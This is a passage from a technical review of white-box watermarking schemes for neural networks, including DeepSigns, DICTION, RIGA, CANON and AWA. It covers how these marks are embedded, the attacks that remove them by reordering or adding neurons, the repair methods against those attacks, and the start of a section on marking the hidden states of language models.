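| Extracted from full outputs | 0.64 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.36 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Unrelated | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

Entangled watermarks did much worse here than in their developers' tests. The sample of ten images was small, since the developers had calculated that they needed 30 to 100 queries. But the measured effect was close to zero in all the distilled and extracted copies, so a larger sample might not have helped much.

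The low p-values for external features are weaker evidence than they look. The test compares the suspect with one unmarked model, so a low value shows only that those two models differ on painted images. It does not show how often independently trained models would differ as much, and the table has only one such model for each data set. Li and colleagues found this kind of false alarm in an earlier method, dataset inference, which tests for traces of the owner's ordinary training data. It gave p-values of 10⁻⁴ or less for models trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10. Using an unusual style should reduce the risk, but someone else could still train a model on images in the same style.

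It is also unclear why the gradient test works on copies that start from random weights, since their hidden units should not correspond to the original's. The classifier may be detecting something simpler, such as how well the suspect model already handles paintings. The style itself seems to matter, because when Li and colleagues replaced it with a white square, the p-value after distillation rose from 10⁻⁷ to 0.17.

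In *MOVE*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) added a version that needs only the suspect model's predicted probabilities, so it does not work on services that return only labels. For the white-box version, they proposed an official registry of commercial models whose staff could demand the registered file in a dispute.

### A 64-bit mark in copied models, 2026

Karim and colleagues returned to multi-bit marks with TwinMark, which writes the same 64 bits into a classifier's features and into its raw output scores. The feature mark uses squared projections where DeepSigns uses averages. Let h(x) be the features of image x, scaled to length 1. Each bit is the sign of

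s = average over x of Σᵢ ±(vᵢ·h(x))²

where the secret key determines the directions vᵢ and the plus and minus signs. The bit therefore depends on whether the features have larger components along one set of secret directions or another. The images can be public.

In ten trials on CIFAR-100, Karim and colleagues copied models that had only the feature mark. When they trained the copy to match the original's features, 2.66% of the mark's bits were wrong and they detected the mark every time. When they trained it to match the class probabilities, 48.12% were wrong and they never detected the mark, even though the copies started from the same initial weights as the originals. This supports the argument about coordinates, but the setup exaggerates the contrast. The owner reads the features through an extra layer that probability matching never trains, so about half the bits were likely to be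 wrong anyway.

The mark in the output scores behaved the opposite way, with 11.41% of its bits wrong after probability matching and 49.69% after feature matching. A multi-bit mark can therefore pass into a copy if the copier imitates the values that contain it. An internal mark can pass this way only if the service returns its features, as embedding services do. Even then, the mark becomes unreadable if the operator rotates the features before serving them, which left 51.41% of the bits wrong in that test.

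TwinMark does not cover services that return only labels. *SEAL* also reports a multi-bit mark that survives distillation, but Karim and colleagues point out that its test trains an already marked student on a different teacher's outputs.

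## Longer signatures and learned projections, 2019–2025

DeepSigns held at most 128 bits in its developers' tests, too few for a hashed signature that tolerates many errors. Two later schemes allowed longer signatures by replacing the secret random matrix with a small neural network, which the owner trains to read the mark. RIGA did this for weight marks in 2019, and DICTION applied the idea to activations in 2022. In their developers' tests, both schemes kept 256-bit signatures intact through attacks that left the model useful. However, a trained network can memorise the signature, so a match is weaker evidence than with a random matrix.

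### Objections to DeepSigns

Bellafqira and Coatrieux designed DICTION to fix several faults they saw in DeepSigns. One is that fine-tuning may change the clusters that DeepSigns fits to a layer's activations. A network can reach similar accuracy with many different sets of weights, and each set groups the images differently. Fine-tuning may move the network from one set to another, so two images that shared a cluster may no longer do so.

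This matters less than it might seem, because the owner never fits the clusters again. The owner reads the mark by averaging the activations of a saved set of images, so the result depends on how far that average moves. Bellafqira and Coatrieux make a stronger argument when they question the use of clustering for long signatures. The DeepSigns loss doesn't keep a marked centre near its starting position, so a long signature may push it far away. The original clusters then have little effect on where the mark ends up.

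Bellafqira and Coatrieux's objection to the trigger images is more serious. DeepSigns uses ordinary training images, so each one belongs to a class with thousands of others. The signature term pulls the trigger images' activations towards the marked centre, while the classifier's own loss treats them like the rest of their class. Once someone fine-tunes the model without the signature term, Bellafqira and Coatrieux expect the trigger images to drift back to their class, erasing the mark. Their own version of DeepSigns is especially vulnerable because it applies the signature term only to the trigger images. Moving the whole class instead would keep the trigger images' activations close to those of the other images in their class.

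They also object that ReLU outputs cannot be negative, but the owner can read the layer's sums before ReLU instead. Their main objection is that longer signatures failed under fine-tuning and overwriting in their tests alongside DICTION.

### RIGA's trained extractor

*RIGA* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2021) is a weight-based scheme, but DICTION borrows its projection, a three-layer network called the extractor. The extractor takes one layer's weights, averaged over the filters if the layer is convolutional, and outputs the signature. The owner trains the extractor and the marked model in alternating steps, so each adapts to the other.

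An extractor trained only on the marked model could output the signature for any input. To prevent this, Wang and Kerschbaum train 500 unmarked models, assign each one a random message, and train the extractor to output each model's message.

A further network, the detector, helps to hide the mark. It learns to tell marked weights from unmarked ones, while the marked model learns to fool it. This arrangement comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them. The marked model's loss is

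E = E₀ + λ₁ d(P(w), b) − λ₂ log D(w)

where E₀ is the loss for the model's normal task, w holds the marked weights, P is the extractor and d is the distance from the signature b. D(w) is the detector's estimate of the probability that the weights are unmarked, so the last term rewards weights that look ordinary.

To test how well the marks were hidden, Wang and Kerschbaum trained an attacking network on 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked digit classifiers. Without the detector's help in hiding the marks, the attack recognised marked models more than 90% of the time for RIGA, the 2017 scheme and DeepSigns. With the detector, accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSigns disturbed the weights least of the three, but the attack still detected its marks, which weakens one of the arguments for marking activations. However, the attacker had an unrealistic advantage because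 it was given the part of the key that locates the marked features.

The 256-bit mark was very robust. Wang and Kerschbaum embedded it in a digit classifier, a larger network that classifies faces by gender, and a network that predicts the star ratings of food reviews. When they fine-tuned all three at much higher learning rates than usual, the bit error rate passed 15% only after accuracy had fallen to about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning on a different data set did no extra damage to the mark. The digit and face networks kept the mark with 99% of their weights pruned. Pruning 95% of the review network's weights left about 20% of the bits wrong, but accuracy had dropped to around 40%.

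Wang and Kerschbaum accept that their mark cannot survive distillation, because it does not change the model's answers. Another limitation is the time needed to train the 500 unmarked models. Bellafqira and Coatrieux cite 14 days for training one ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a single older graphics processor. At that rate, training 500 would take about 19 years.

### How DICTION works

DICTION replaces the trigger photographs with images of random pixels drawn from a normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in the tests. The owner can generate new trigger images at any time and has to store only the mean and variance.

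The owner keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to carry the mark. Let f(z) be the original's activations at the chosen layer for a noise image z, and f\*(z) those of the marked copy. The projection P is a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and one output for each signature bit. Each round of embedding has four steps:

1. Generate noise images with the same dimensions as the training images.
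2. Run them through both models and record the activations at the chosen layer.
3. Train P to output the signature b for the marked copy's activations and a random string bᵣ for the original's.
4. Train the marked copy on its normal task, while also adjusting it so that P reads b from its activations.

The owner repeats this until the BER is zero and the accuracy is acceptable. The complete loss is

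E = E₀ + λ [d(P(f\*(z)), b) + d(P(f(z)), bᵣ)]

where d is the cross-entropy and λ is 1 in the tests. The marked copy's weights respond to E₀ and the first distance. The projection's weights respond to both distances but not to E₀.

To read the mark, the owner runs noise images through the suspect model, applies the projection P to each set of activations, averages the outputs and rounds the averages to bits. DeepSigns instead averages the activations first and then projects the result.

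Bellafqira and Coatrieux train both P and the layers up to the marked one to reduce the same distance, d(P(f\*(z)), b). They compare these layers to a GAN's generator and P to its discriminator, but the comparison is loose because a GAN's two networks are trained with opposing objectives. RIGA's detector is closer to a GAN's discriminator.

Using noise images addresses the objection about drifting triggers. Noise has no correct class, so the owner can change the classifier's activations on it without pulling any photograph away from its class. Ordinary fine-tuning uses photographs, so it does not directly push the noise activations back.

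DICTION also leaves fewer traces in the marked layer. In a plain network for MNIST digits, Bellafqira and Coatrieux measured activations with a mean of 1.42 and a standard deviation of 0.81 before marking. DICTION left these almost unchanged at 1.42 and 0.82, but DeepSigns shifted them to −0.01 and 0.38. They then trained an attacking network on 700 marked and 700 unmarked digit classifiers to tell the two apart, and it did no better than guessing on new classifiers.

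### Tests with 256 bits

Bellafqira and Coatrieux put a 256-bit signature in the second-to-last layer of four small image classifiers. They compared DICTION with their own version of DeepSigns and with ResEncrypt, a weight-based scheme from 2022. All three could be read without error before any attack. The table shows the 2025 results, with fine-tuning for 100 epochs and overwriting by a second 256-bit mark:

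| | Plain network, MNIST | Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | LeNet, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unmarked | 98.06% | 87.17% | 91.70% | 99.16% |
| Accuracy, DICTION | 98.06% | 85.65% | 91.58% | 99.10% |
| Accuracy, DeepSigns | 97.73% | 85.18% | 91.36% | 98.75% |
| Wrong bits after fine-tuning, DICTION | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong bits after fine-tuning, DeepSigns | 14.5% | 2.3% | 16.4% | 33.2% |
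| Wrong bits after fine-tuning, ResEncrypt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.7% |
| Wrong bits after overwriting, DICTION | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong bits after overwriting, DeepSigns | 19.9% | 36.7% | 39.1% | 48.4% |
| Wrong bits after overwriting, ResEncrypt | 52.7% | 0 | 0 | 40.6% |

DICTION also kept every bit when the second mark was 512 bits long. It tolerated 90% to 95% pruning, compared with 80% for ResEncrypt and less for DeepSigns. In ResNet-18, Bellafqira and Coatrieux tried other layers, a combination of layers and a deeper projection, and again found no wrong bits after fine-tuning, overwriting or 80% pruning.

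The summary of the 2025 article overstates these results in two places. It says DICTION's accuracy is within 0.5% of the unmarked model's, but the small convolutional network lost 1.5 percentage points. It also reports a BER above 0.3 for competing methods under fine-tuning and overwriting, but for fine-tuning this held only for LeNet. ResEncrypt kept every bit in both CIFAR-10 networks under both attacks.

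Darvish Rouhani and colleagues had tested DeepSigns against fine-tuning only at a low learning rate, arguing that a higher one would ruin the model. Bellafqira and Coatrieux started at ten times the final training rate and reduced it after 20 epochs. All four DeepSigns networks lost watermark bits but ended up slightly more accurate than they were just after marking. So a higher rate need not ruin the model, at least when the attacker has all the training data.

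DICTION takes more computation to embed than DeepSigns because the owner has to train a second network. Embedding took two minutes in the plain MNIST network, which had taken less than three minutes to train. In ResNet-18 it took under six minutes, compared with 49 minutes for training. Bellafqira and Coatrieux did not test model extraction or fine-tuning for a new task, and they leave language models to future work.

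### Was DeepSigns tested fairly?

DeepSigns failed with a 256-bit signature, which is twice the limit its developers gave for their CIFAR-10 networks and four times their limit for MNIST. This failure supports the complaint about capacity, but it does not show how well a shorter signature would work.

LeNet was especially hard to watermark because its marked layer was small. Bellafqira and Coatrieux split the signature between two class centres, with 128 bits in each. In the other networks the marked layer had 512 units, or four for each bit. LeNet's layer had only 64, so the signature needed two bits per unit, the theoretical maximum for a random matrix. In the 2022 preprint, they could not embed the full signature in LeNet, and 12.5% of the bits were wrong before any attack.

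The results also changed a great deal between the two versions of the paper. These are the shares of DeepSigns bits that were wrong after 100 epochs of fine-tuning:

| | Plain network | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 preprint | 50.8% | 41.8% | 33.6% | 55.5% |
| 2025 article | 14.5% | 2.3% | 16.4% | 33.2% |

In 2022, Bellafqira and Coatrieux set the strength of both DeepSigns regularisers to 1. In 2025 they used 0.01, the developers' own value, and reported 2% wrong bits instead of 42%. They do not explain the improvement, and other settings changed too, but the newer figures are probably fairer. The size of the difference shows that DeepSigns is very sensitive to how it is implemented.

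Studies disagree on whether DeepSigns survives overwriting. Chen and colleagues, whose team included the developers of DeepSigns, found no wrong bits after this attack. Wang and Kerschbaum, who were promoting a rival scheme, also found DeepSigns robust in a digit classifier with a 256-bit signature. Bellafqira and Coatrieux, however, found 20% to 48% of the bits wrong. The cause could be their changes to DeepSigns, the strength of the attack or the width of the marked layer, but none of the papers varies these separately. It seems safest to conclude that DeepSigns can resist overwriting, but that an owner should not count on this with a long signature.

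### Could the projection find the signature in any model?

A random projection matrix has no trainable parameters, so the signature has to come from the model. DICTION instead learns its projection, using a network with 512 inputs, 256 hidden units and 256 outputs. This network has 197,120 trainable parameters, far more than it needs to memorise a 256-bit signature.

The simplest way to cheat is to set the weights of the projection's last layer to zero and its biases to 5 for each 1 in the signature and −5 for each 0. The sigmoid turns these into 0.993 and 0.007, so the projection outputs the full signature for every network, marked or not.

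Training against the original model rules out a projection with a constant output, since one output cannot equal both b and bᵣ. The projection therefore has to respond to some difference between the two models, though this safeguard is incomplete.

The description of DICTION does not specify whether the random string bᵣ stays the same throughout training. If it does, this leaves a gap, because bᵣ would agree with a 256-bit signature in about 128 places, and the projection could give a constant output in all of them without any penalty. An unrelated model might then match those 128 bits automatically and half of the rest by luck, for a total of about 75%. The probability of matching that many bits by flipping fair coins is below one in a thousand trillion. Drawing a new bᵣ at every step would close the gap, because the projection's best output for the original model would then be close to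 0.5 on every bit.

A broader problem is that the projection learns to distinguish the marked copy from only one other model, the original. This does not determine what it will output for a model that someone else trained. RIGA's 500 unmarked models give much better coverage, but DICTION needs less computation largely because it does without them.

The projection could also learn to work as a switch that outputs b if the activations look like the marked copy's and bᵣ if they do not. All 256 bits would then tend to be right or wrong together, so the marked model would supply only about one bit of evidence. The binomial formula would be almost useless for estimating the false-alarm rate.

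Wang and Kerschbaum come close to describing this when they attribute RIGA's large capacity to the extractor's adjustable parameters. They used RIGA to embed a colour logo of 128 × 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers. Much of that picture may be stored in the extractor rather than in the marked model. A switch would also produce DICTION's consistently zero error rates, although a very robust ordinary mark would too.

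There is little direct evidence on false alarms. Wang and Kerschbaum embedded the same logo in two models with the same design and training data, then applied one model's extractor to the other. They got an extremely blurred image in which the logo was barely recognisable, if at all. This is somewhat reassuring, but they tested only one pair of models and judged the result by eye. Any remaining trace of the logo may have come partly from the extractor.

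Bellafqira and Coatrieux present DICTION's training method as the safeguard against false alarms and report no bit error rates on unmarked models. They had trained 800 unmarked LeNet networks for the detection test, and reading the signature from those would have been a good way to measure false alarms.

A learned projection also makes forgery harder to rule out. Yao and colleagues' remedy, computing the signature from the key, is hard to apply here because the owner needs the signature before training the projection. The owner can still commit to the finished projection in advance, but a judge should also test it on independently trained models, since nobody can tell by inspecting the projection whether it was trained to produce the signature from unrelated models too.

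### Feature maps and recurrent states

Bellafqira and Coatrieux say they know of only one other scheme that reads a signature from activations, DeepSigns, but Yao and colleagues list two more. One of them, from *A Feature-Map-Based Large-Payload DNN Watermarking Algorithm* (Li, Abady and colleagues, 2021), puts the message in feature maps, the grids of activations that convolutional filters produce. Feature maps offer much more room than a final hidden layer. A layer with 64 filters and 32 × 32 grids has 65,536 activations, while the final hidden layer has 512 in most of the networks above.

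Owners can also embed long signatures in weights without a learned projection. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a larger payload than the 2017 scheme and less effect on accuracy, but slightly less robustness. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) spreads the message over secretly chosen weights, which the owner sets before training and keeps fixed. Its mark survived retraining on a different data set for a different task. There is no comparable evidence for DeepSigns or DICTION, so a weight mark may be the better choice for a model that others will adapt.

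The other scheme on Yao and colleagues' list protects a network that writes captions for photographs. Lim, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Protect, Show, Attend and Tell*, mark its recurrent part, which produces one word at a time and carries a list of 512 numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. They embed two things in it. A secret key changes the hidden state at every step, either by addition or by multiplication, and the captions deteriorate if someone substitutes a wrong key. The signature is the pattern of plus and minus signs in the hidden state, which the owner writes with the regulariser

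Σᵢ max(γ − hᵢgᵢ, 0)

Here hᵢ is a number in the hidden state, gᵢ is the sign the owner wants (+1 or −1), and γ is a safety margin. If γ is 0.1 and the wanted sign is +1, a value of −0.05 gives a penalty of 0.15, and any value above 0.1 gives none. The hidden state can be negative, so the ReLU problem does not arise. The owner can read the signs while the network captions any image, so the method needs no trained projection or special trigger set.

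The mark lowered a standard caption-quality score from 94.3 to about 91.5 on MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. After pruning removed 60% of the weights, the signature detection rate, apparently the share of correct signs, was still above 91% on MS-COCO and 84% on the smaller Flickr30k collection. The rate fell further, from almost 100% to between 70% and 73%, when Lim and colleagues took a model trained on one collection and fine-tuned it on the other.

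Lim and colleagues treat this as a limitation and rely on the secret key as backup evidence, but they concede that an attacker who knows the key and the training procedure can replace both key and signature. Still, a match on 70% of 512 signs is about nine standard deviations above what fair coin flips would give. That would be strong evidence if the signature were random and an unmarked model matched half of it. But Lim and colleagues suggest a signature that spells out the owner's name, and they do not report how many signs match in an unmarked captioning model, so a judge could not tell how strong the evidence from a 70% match is.

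## Reordered and added neurons, 2023–2026

In 2021, Lukas and colleagues made the DeepSigns mark unreadable by reordering a layer's hidden units. Reordering is one of several ways to rewrite a network so that it gives exactly the same answers through different activations. In 2023 such rewrites defeated the published reading procedures of nine white-box schemes, and researchers have since found ways to undo them. These repairs mostly require a saved copy of the marked model or records made from it. They have worked well against reordering, but there is less evidence that they work against added units.

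### Same answers, different activations

Take a network with one input x, three hidden ReLU units and one output. The hidden units multiply x by 2, 9 and 1, and the output adds their activations with weights 2, 1 and −3. For any positive x the output is

2·2x + 1·9x − 3·1x = 10x

For a negative x every unit gives zero, and so does the output.

Suppose the trigger inputs are positive and average 0.1, so the average activations are (0.2, 0.9, 0.1). Their dot products with the columns from the earlier examples, a₁ = (1, 0.5, −0.2) and a₂ = (−0.6, 1, 0.4), are 0.63 and 0.82, so the owner reads the signature 11.

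Now swap the first two units, together with their output weights:

1·9x + 2·2x − 3·1x = 10x

The function is the same, but the averages are now (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). The products become 0.98 and −0.30, so the owner reads 10. Restoring the original order would restore the signature, but an owner who doesn't know the new order cannot try every possible order, because a layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ of them. *Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) works through the same kind of swap in matrix form.

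Rescaling has a similar effect. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's output. Rescaling the first unit in the original order this way changes the averages to (2, 0.9, 0.1). The second product then falls to −0.26, and the owner again reads the mark as 10.

A network can also gain units that have no net effect. A new unit may have outgoing weights of zero, several new units may cancel each other out, or several units may together produce the same effect as one old unit. The layer then no longer fits the matrix A.

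*A hitchhiker's guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) explains that which layer's order matters depends on the scheme. In the 2017 scheme, the order of the marked layer's filters is irrelevant, but reordering the layer before it scrambles the averaged vector. DeepSigns reads the marked layer's outputs, so it is affected by reordering that layer but not the one before it. This may be why DeepSigns was the only scheme to fail the reordering test in 2021.

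When De Sousa Trias and colleagues reordered the neurons in every layer, both schemes failed, while the networks performed exactly as before. DeepSigns still recovered 10 of its 16 bits (62.5%) in one CIFAR-10 classifier and 11 (68.75%) in another, but random guessing would do at least that well about 23% and 11% of the time, respectively.

### Nine schemes, 2023

In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested nine watermarking schemes against an attack that combines adding neurons with reordering and rescaling. The attack needs no data, training or knowledge of the mark, and each model's performance was identical before and after it. The table gives that performance and the share of wrong bits at which they counted the mark as lost.

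| Scheme | Mark read from | Task | Performance | Lost at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 scheme | Weights | Classifying photographs (CIFAR-10) | 91.55% | 43.86% |
| RIGA | Weights | Classifying images | 95.90% | 42.74% |
| IPR-GAN | Weights | Generating images of birds | 54.33 (FID, lower is better) | 41.96% |
| Greedy Residuals | Weights | Classifying photographs (Caltech-256) | 55.05% | 43.77% |
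| Lottery | Pattern of pruned weights | Classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) | 66.40% | 34.50% |
| DeepSigns | Activations | Classifying photographs (CIFAR-10) | 89.94% | 42.68% |
| IPR-IC | Activations | Captioning photographs (COCO) | 72.06 (BLEU-1, higher is better) | 46.22% |
| DeepIPR | Passport layers | Classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) | 67.94% | 46.26% |
| Passport-aware normalization | Passport layers | Classifying images | 74.78% | 45.79% |

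IPR-IC is Lim and colleagues' mark in the hidden state of a captioning network, and DeepIPR is a version of Fan and colleagues' passports.

All nine schemes failed. For every scheme except Greedy Residuals, the published reading procedure could not run because the layer no longer had the expected size. That alone is weak evidence against the schemes, since any examiner would notice the extra units and try to correct for them. So Yan and colleagues trimmed each layer back to its original size, keeping the units with the largest weights, and read the marks again.

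DeepSigns then had 47.59% of its bits wrong. The captioning mark had 56.95% or 52.60% wrong, depending on the kind of unit added. Adding fewer than 5% extra units was usually enough to lose the mark. The exception was Lottery, which stores a QR code in the pattern of weights that pruning removed. The code became readable again after trimming, so a simple correction to the reading procedure would have recovered it.

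Yan and colleagues also tried a less crude remedy than trimming by weight size. They assumed an examiner who knew exactly how the rewrite worked and could remove every added unit. The examiner still could not read the marks, which they attribute to the remaining changes of scale. They write that an examiner with the original model could also recover the order and scale, but they give no figures for this.

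The problem also affects DeepJudge, a tool that looks for copying without a watermark by comparing two models' behaviour. It uses four measures of hidden activations. Yan and colleagues report that it fails too, but in their results after trimming, all four measures missed the copy for two kinds of added unit and caught it for the third.

### Restoring the order

The obvious way to undo the reordering is to compare the suspect model with the original and put each unit back where it was. A 2022 attempt identified units by their responses to 160 specially made inputs. In *A hitchhiker's guide*, De Sousa Trias and colleagues object that its success varied widely and that the owner had to keep 163,840 numbers secret to protect a layer of 73,728 weights.

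*Find the Lady* matches units by their weights rather than their outputs. For each unit in the original network, it finds the suspect unit whose incoming weights have the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors align in direction. Weights can distinguish units that behave alike. In one example, two units in an image classifier had identical outputs on the images tested, but the cosine similarity of their weights was only −0.02. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so a unit can still be matched after its incoming weights are rescaled, and comparing the magnitudes of the two weight vectors then reveals the change of scale.

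*Find the Lady* reports how many units the method returned to their correct positions after the second-to-last layer of nine networks had been reordered and the weights altered. After fine-tuning for up to 10% of the original training time, it restored every unit in every network, including a vision transformer. It was less accurate after pruning. With 99% of that layer's weights removed, it still placed 99.6% of the units correctly in a ResNet-18, but only 78.8% in a ResNet-101, whose classification error had risen from 22.6% to just 26.0%. In YOLO, which locates objects in photographs, the method placed only 65.9% of the units correctly after 91% pruning, although the network had lost almost no performance.

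An imperfect repair may be good enough. By the earlier argument about margins, misplacing a fifth of the units removes about a fifth of each bit's margin and adds a random drift of about 0.45‖μ‖. In a 512-unit layer, a 128-bit signature with the best possible margins should lose almost no bits, but a 512-bit one would lose many.

### Removing the added units, 2026

*Find the Lady* did not test added units. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) address them with CANON, a method presented in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* CANON runs probe inputs through the suspect model and looks for groups of units that switch on and off together, with activations in a fixed proportion. It then adds up each group's outgoing weights, adjusted for scale. If the total is close to zero in every later layer that uses the group, the group has no effect and CANON deletes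 it. Otherwise, it merges the group into one unit. It makes matching changes throughout the network, which matters in modern designs where several branches share the same activations.

Jiang and colleagues report 100% recovery for the same nine schemes in four image classifiers. This figure depends on matching the repaired layer to a clean copy of the marked model, allowing for differences in order and scale. The table shows the share of the signature that matched without that step in ResNet-18 after they had widened each layer by 20%, with ranges over five combinations of added units. The last column comes from a milder test without deliberate reordering or rescaling.

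| Scheme | After the rewrite | Repaired and matched to a clean copy | Repaired only | Repaired only, milder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 scheme | 45–61% | 100% | 43–60% | 58–100% |
| RIGA | 45% | 98% | 98–99% | 97% |
| IPR-GAN | 52–57% | 100% | 48–52% | 63–100% |
| Greedy Residuals | 46–57% | 100% | 50–52% | 51–61% |
| Lottery | 46–55% | 100% | 48–50% | 48–57% |
| DeepSigns | 48–55% | 100% | 45–50% | 59–100% |
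| IPR-IC | 41–52% | 100% | 46–53% | 55–93% |
| DeepIPR | 41% | 100% | 36–61% | 58–100% |
| Passport-aware normalization | 50–57% | 100% | 46–61% | 59–100% |

RIGA's 98% also counts as a full recovery, because the untouched model scored the same. The results were similar for the other three classifiers and with layers widened by 50%.

CANON can remove the added units without the original model, but reading the mark still requires it, so Jiang and colleagues' claim that CANON does not need the original model is only partly true. Without a clean copy, both activation marks remained at chance level. Even in the milder test, DeepSigns recovered fully from only three of the five combinations.

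The 100% figure is convincing when a clean copy is available, but we learn little from it about watermarks. Every unit in the marked layers matched its original with no measurable error, so the suspect was plainly a copy before anyone read a signature. The remaining question is who had the model first, and a dated commitment to the clean copy would establish that without a watermark.

Unlike the other schemes, RIGA was readable without a clean copy. Its trained extractor may have learned to output the signature for almost any weights of the right size. Jiang and colleagues checked that CANON leaves intact marked models alone, but they report no readings from unmarked ones. Averaging the filters does not explain why RIGA differs, since the 2017 scheme averages them too.

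CANON usually takes well under a minute. Most of the tests used handwritten digits, with a further set on CIFAR-100, but this narrow range matters less than usual because the method depends more on the network's structure than on its task. A bigger limitation is that CANON does not carry its changes through attention layers, which are central to language models.

### Matching units by what they do

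*AWA*, by Akimenkov, Obydenkov and colleagues (2026), identifies units by their activations. Before releasing a model, the owner runs a fixed set of inputs through it and saves the activations of the marked layer and the layer before it. In a dispute, the owner runs the same inputs through the suspect model and finds the one-to-one pairing of units that gives the highest total cosine similarity between the saved and new activations. The owner then uses this pairing to restore the weights to their original order and reads the mark as usual.

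They tested AWA on NeuralMark, which marks a network's weights rather than its activations. Reordering left NeuralMark with 48% of its bits wrong on CIFAR-10 and 44% on Caltech-101, another photo dataset, and AWA reduced both figures to zero. AWA can also introduce a few errors, because it sometimes misplaces units that nobody had moved. After an overwriting attack without any reordering, NeuralMark had no wrong bits on its own but 3% to 5% with AWA, though the owner could still detect the mark every time.

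Akimenkov and colleagues also reordered a ResNet-18 that they had already fine-tuned or overwritten for 100 epochs. AWA still paired nearly all the units correctly, but it was less accurate when they had pruned 90% to 99% of the weights. In the same tests, the *Find the Lady* method failed to restore the order reliably, which is surprising given its developers' results. One possible reason is that Akimenkov and colleagues reordered the marked layer's inputs as well as its filters. Activations can be compared directly, but comparing weights works only if the inputs are already back in order, so a repair based on weights has to start at the first layer and work forwards.

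A mark that does not depend on the order of neurons avoids this problem. EncWM, a weight-based scheme from 2022, averages all the small grids of weights in a layer before reading them, and it lost no bits to reordering in the same study. However, 36% to 39% of its bits were wrong after the filter-shifting attack, while NeuralMark had no errors after the same attack.

### Training or pruning after the rewrite

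When neurons are only reordered, fine-tuning can come before or after the reordering with the same effect. A neuron's position in its layer does not affect how it trains, so the results of *AWA* and *Find the Lady* should hold in either case. The order also makes no difference when pruning the smallest weights.

CANON recognises added units because their activations are exactly proportional and their effects cancel, but further training disturbs both properties. How training changes a unit's incoming weights depends on its outgoing weights, so if two units replace one original unit, their incoming weights will gradually diverge. A unit whose outgoing weights are zero can acquire nonzero ones and begin to affect the network's output. Pruning can remove a connection from one unit in a group but not from the others, so that their effects no longer cancel. CANON tolerates small deviations, but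 Jiang and colleagues did not test it on models fine-tuned or pruned after the rewrite.

An owner with a clean copy could look for the closest match to each original unit and ignore the added ones. AWA seems well suited to this because it compares activations on the same inputs and does not need the earlier layers to have their original size, but Akimenkov and colleagues did not test it on added units. This kind of repair does not help with a copy trained from a model's answers.

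Any repair based on matching can also cause false alarms. Suppose an unrelated model has average activations of (0.8, 0.3, 0.1), which the owner reads as 10. If the owner rearranges the units to resemble the original averages of (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), the activations become (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) and the reading becomes 11, so the rearrangement itself has supplied the missing bit. In a layer of 512 units, the choice of order provides nearly 3,900 bits of freedom, far more than a 128-bit signature requires.

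None of the repair studies reports how often an unrelated model matches the signature after the same repair. A judge could reduce the risk of a false match by requiring the owner to pair units using inputs other than the trigger images, and by rejecting the result unless the paired units are much more alike than units paired across independently trained models.

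## Marks in the hidden states of language models, 2025–2026

The developers of many language models publish the weights and expect others to change them. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, cite Llama, Mixtral, Qwen and Gemma as examples, and note that ownership matters more as such models become easier to download, adapt and pass on. A mark in one of these models has to survive three changes that users routinely make.

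LoRA fine-tuning, quantisation and merging all change a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains two small matrices and adds their product to a large one. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but a LoRA of rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision to save memory. With 8 bits, simple rounding moves a weight by at most 0.4% of the largest weight in its matrix, and with 4 bits by at most 7%. Merging takes a weighted average of two models' weights, as in Rio-3.5, which blends Nex and Qwen.

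A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector of activations for every token, called its hidden state. In most of the language models that researchers have marked through hidden states, this vector has about 4,000 numbers, compared with 512 in the last hidden layer of many image classifiers. A final matrix turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which determines how likely that token is to come next. Four schemes from 2025 and 2026 mark language models through their hidden states, and each scheme's developers ran the attacks on it themselves.

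### One fact for each bit

*SEAL*, from November 2025, stores each bit of the signature in the hidden state for one fact, so a 64-bit signature needs 64 facts. The owner chooses facts that the model already completes with a probability above about 0.9, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and calls them anchors. For each anchor, the owner draws two secret random vectors, v₀ and v₁, which are perpendicular and have length 1. The bit is 1 if the hidden state for "Paris" is closer in direction to v₁ than to v₀.

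The owner then works out how to shift each hidden state h. The best offset δ minimises

−log P(France | h + δ) + λ₁ KL(y ‖ p) + λ₂ ‖p − y‖²

The first term keeps "France" as the answer. To get p, the owner takes the cosine between h + δ and each of the 128 secret vectors, then uses a softmax to convert the cosines into shares that add up to 1. The target y gives the wanted vector a share of 1 and the others 0, and KL measures how far p is from y. As published, the formula doesn't allow p to match y. Even if h + δ had a cosine of 1 with the wanted vector and 0 with the other 127, the wanted vector's share would be e/(e + 127), or about 2%. The pull on h + δ toward the wanted vector therefore stays strong until the two are nearly aligned, whereas in DeepSigns the pull fades once a bit has a comfortable margin.

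To make the offsets permanent, the owner edits the weights with a method that other researchers developed for correcting facts in language models. The method treats part of a layer as a lookup table, in which each token produces a key vector k and a matrix turns that key into an addition to the hidden state. The owner changes the matrix by

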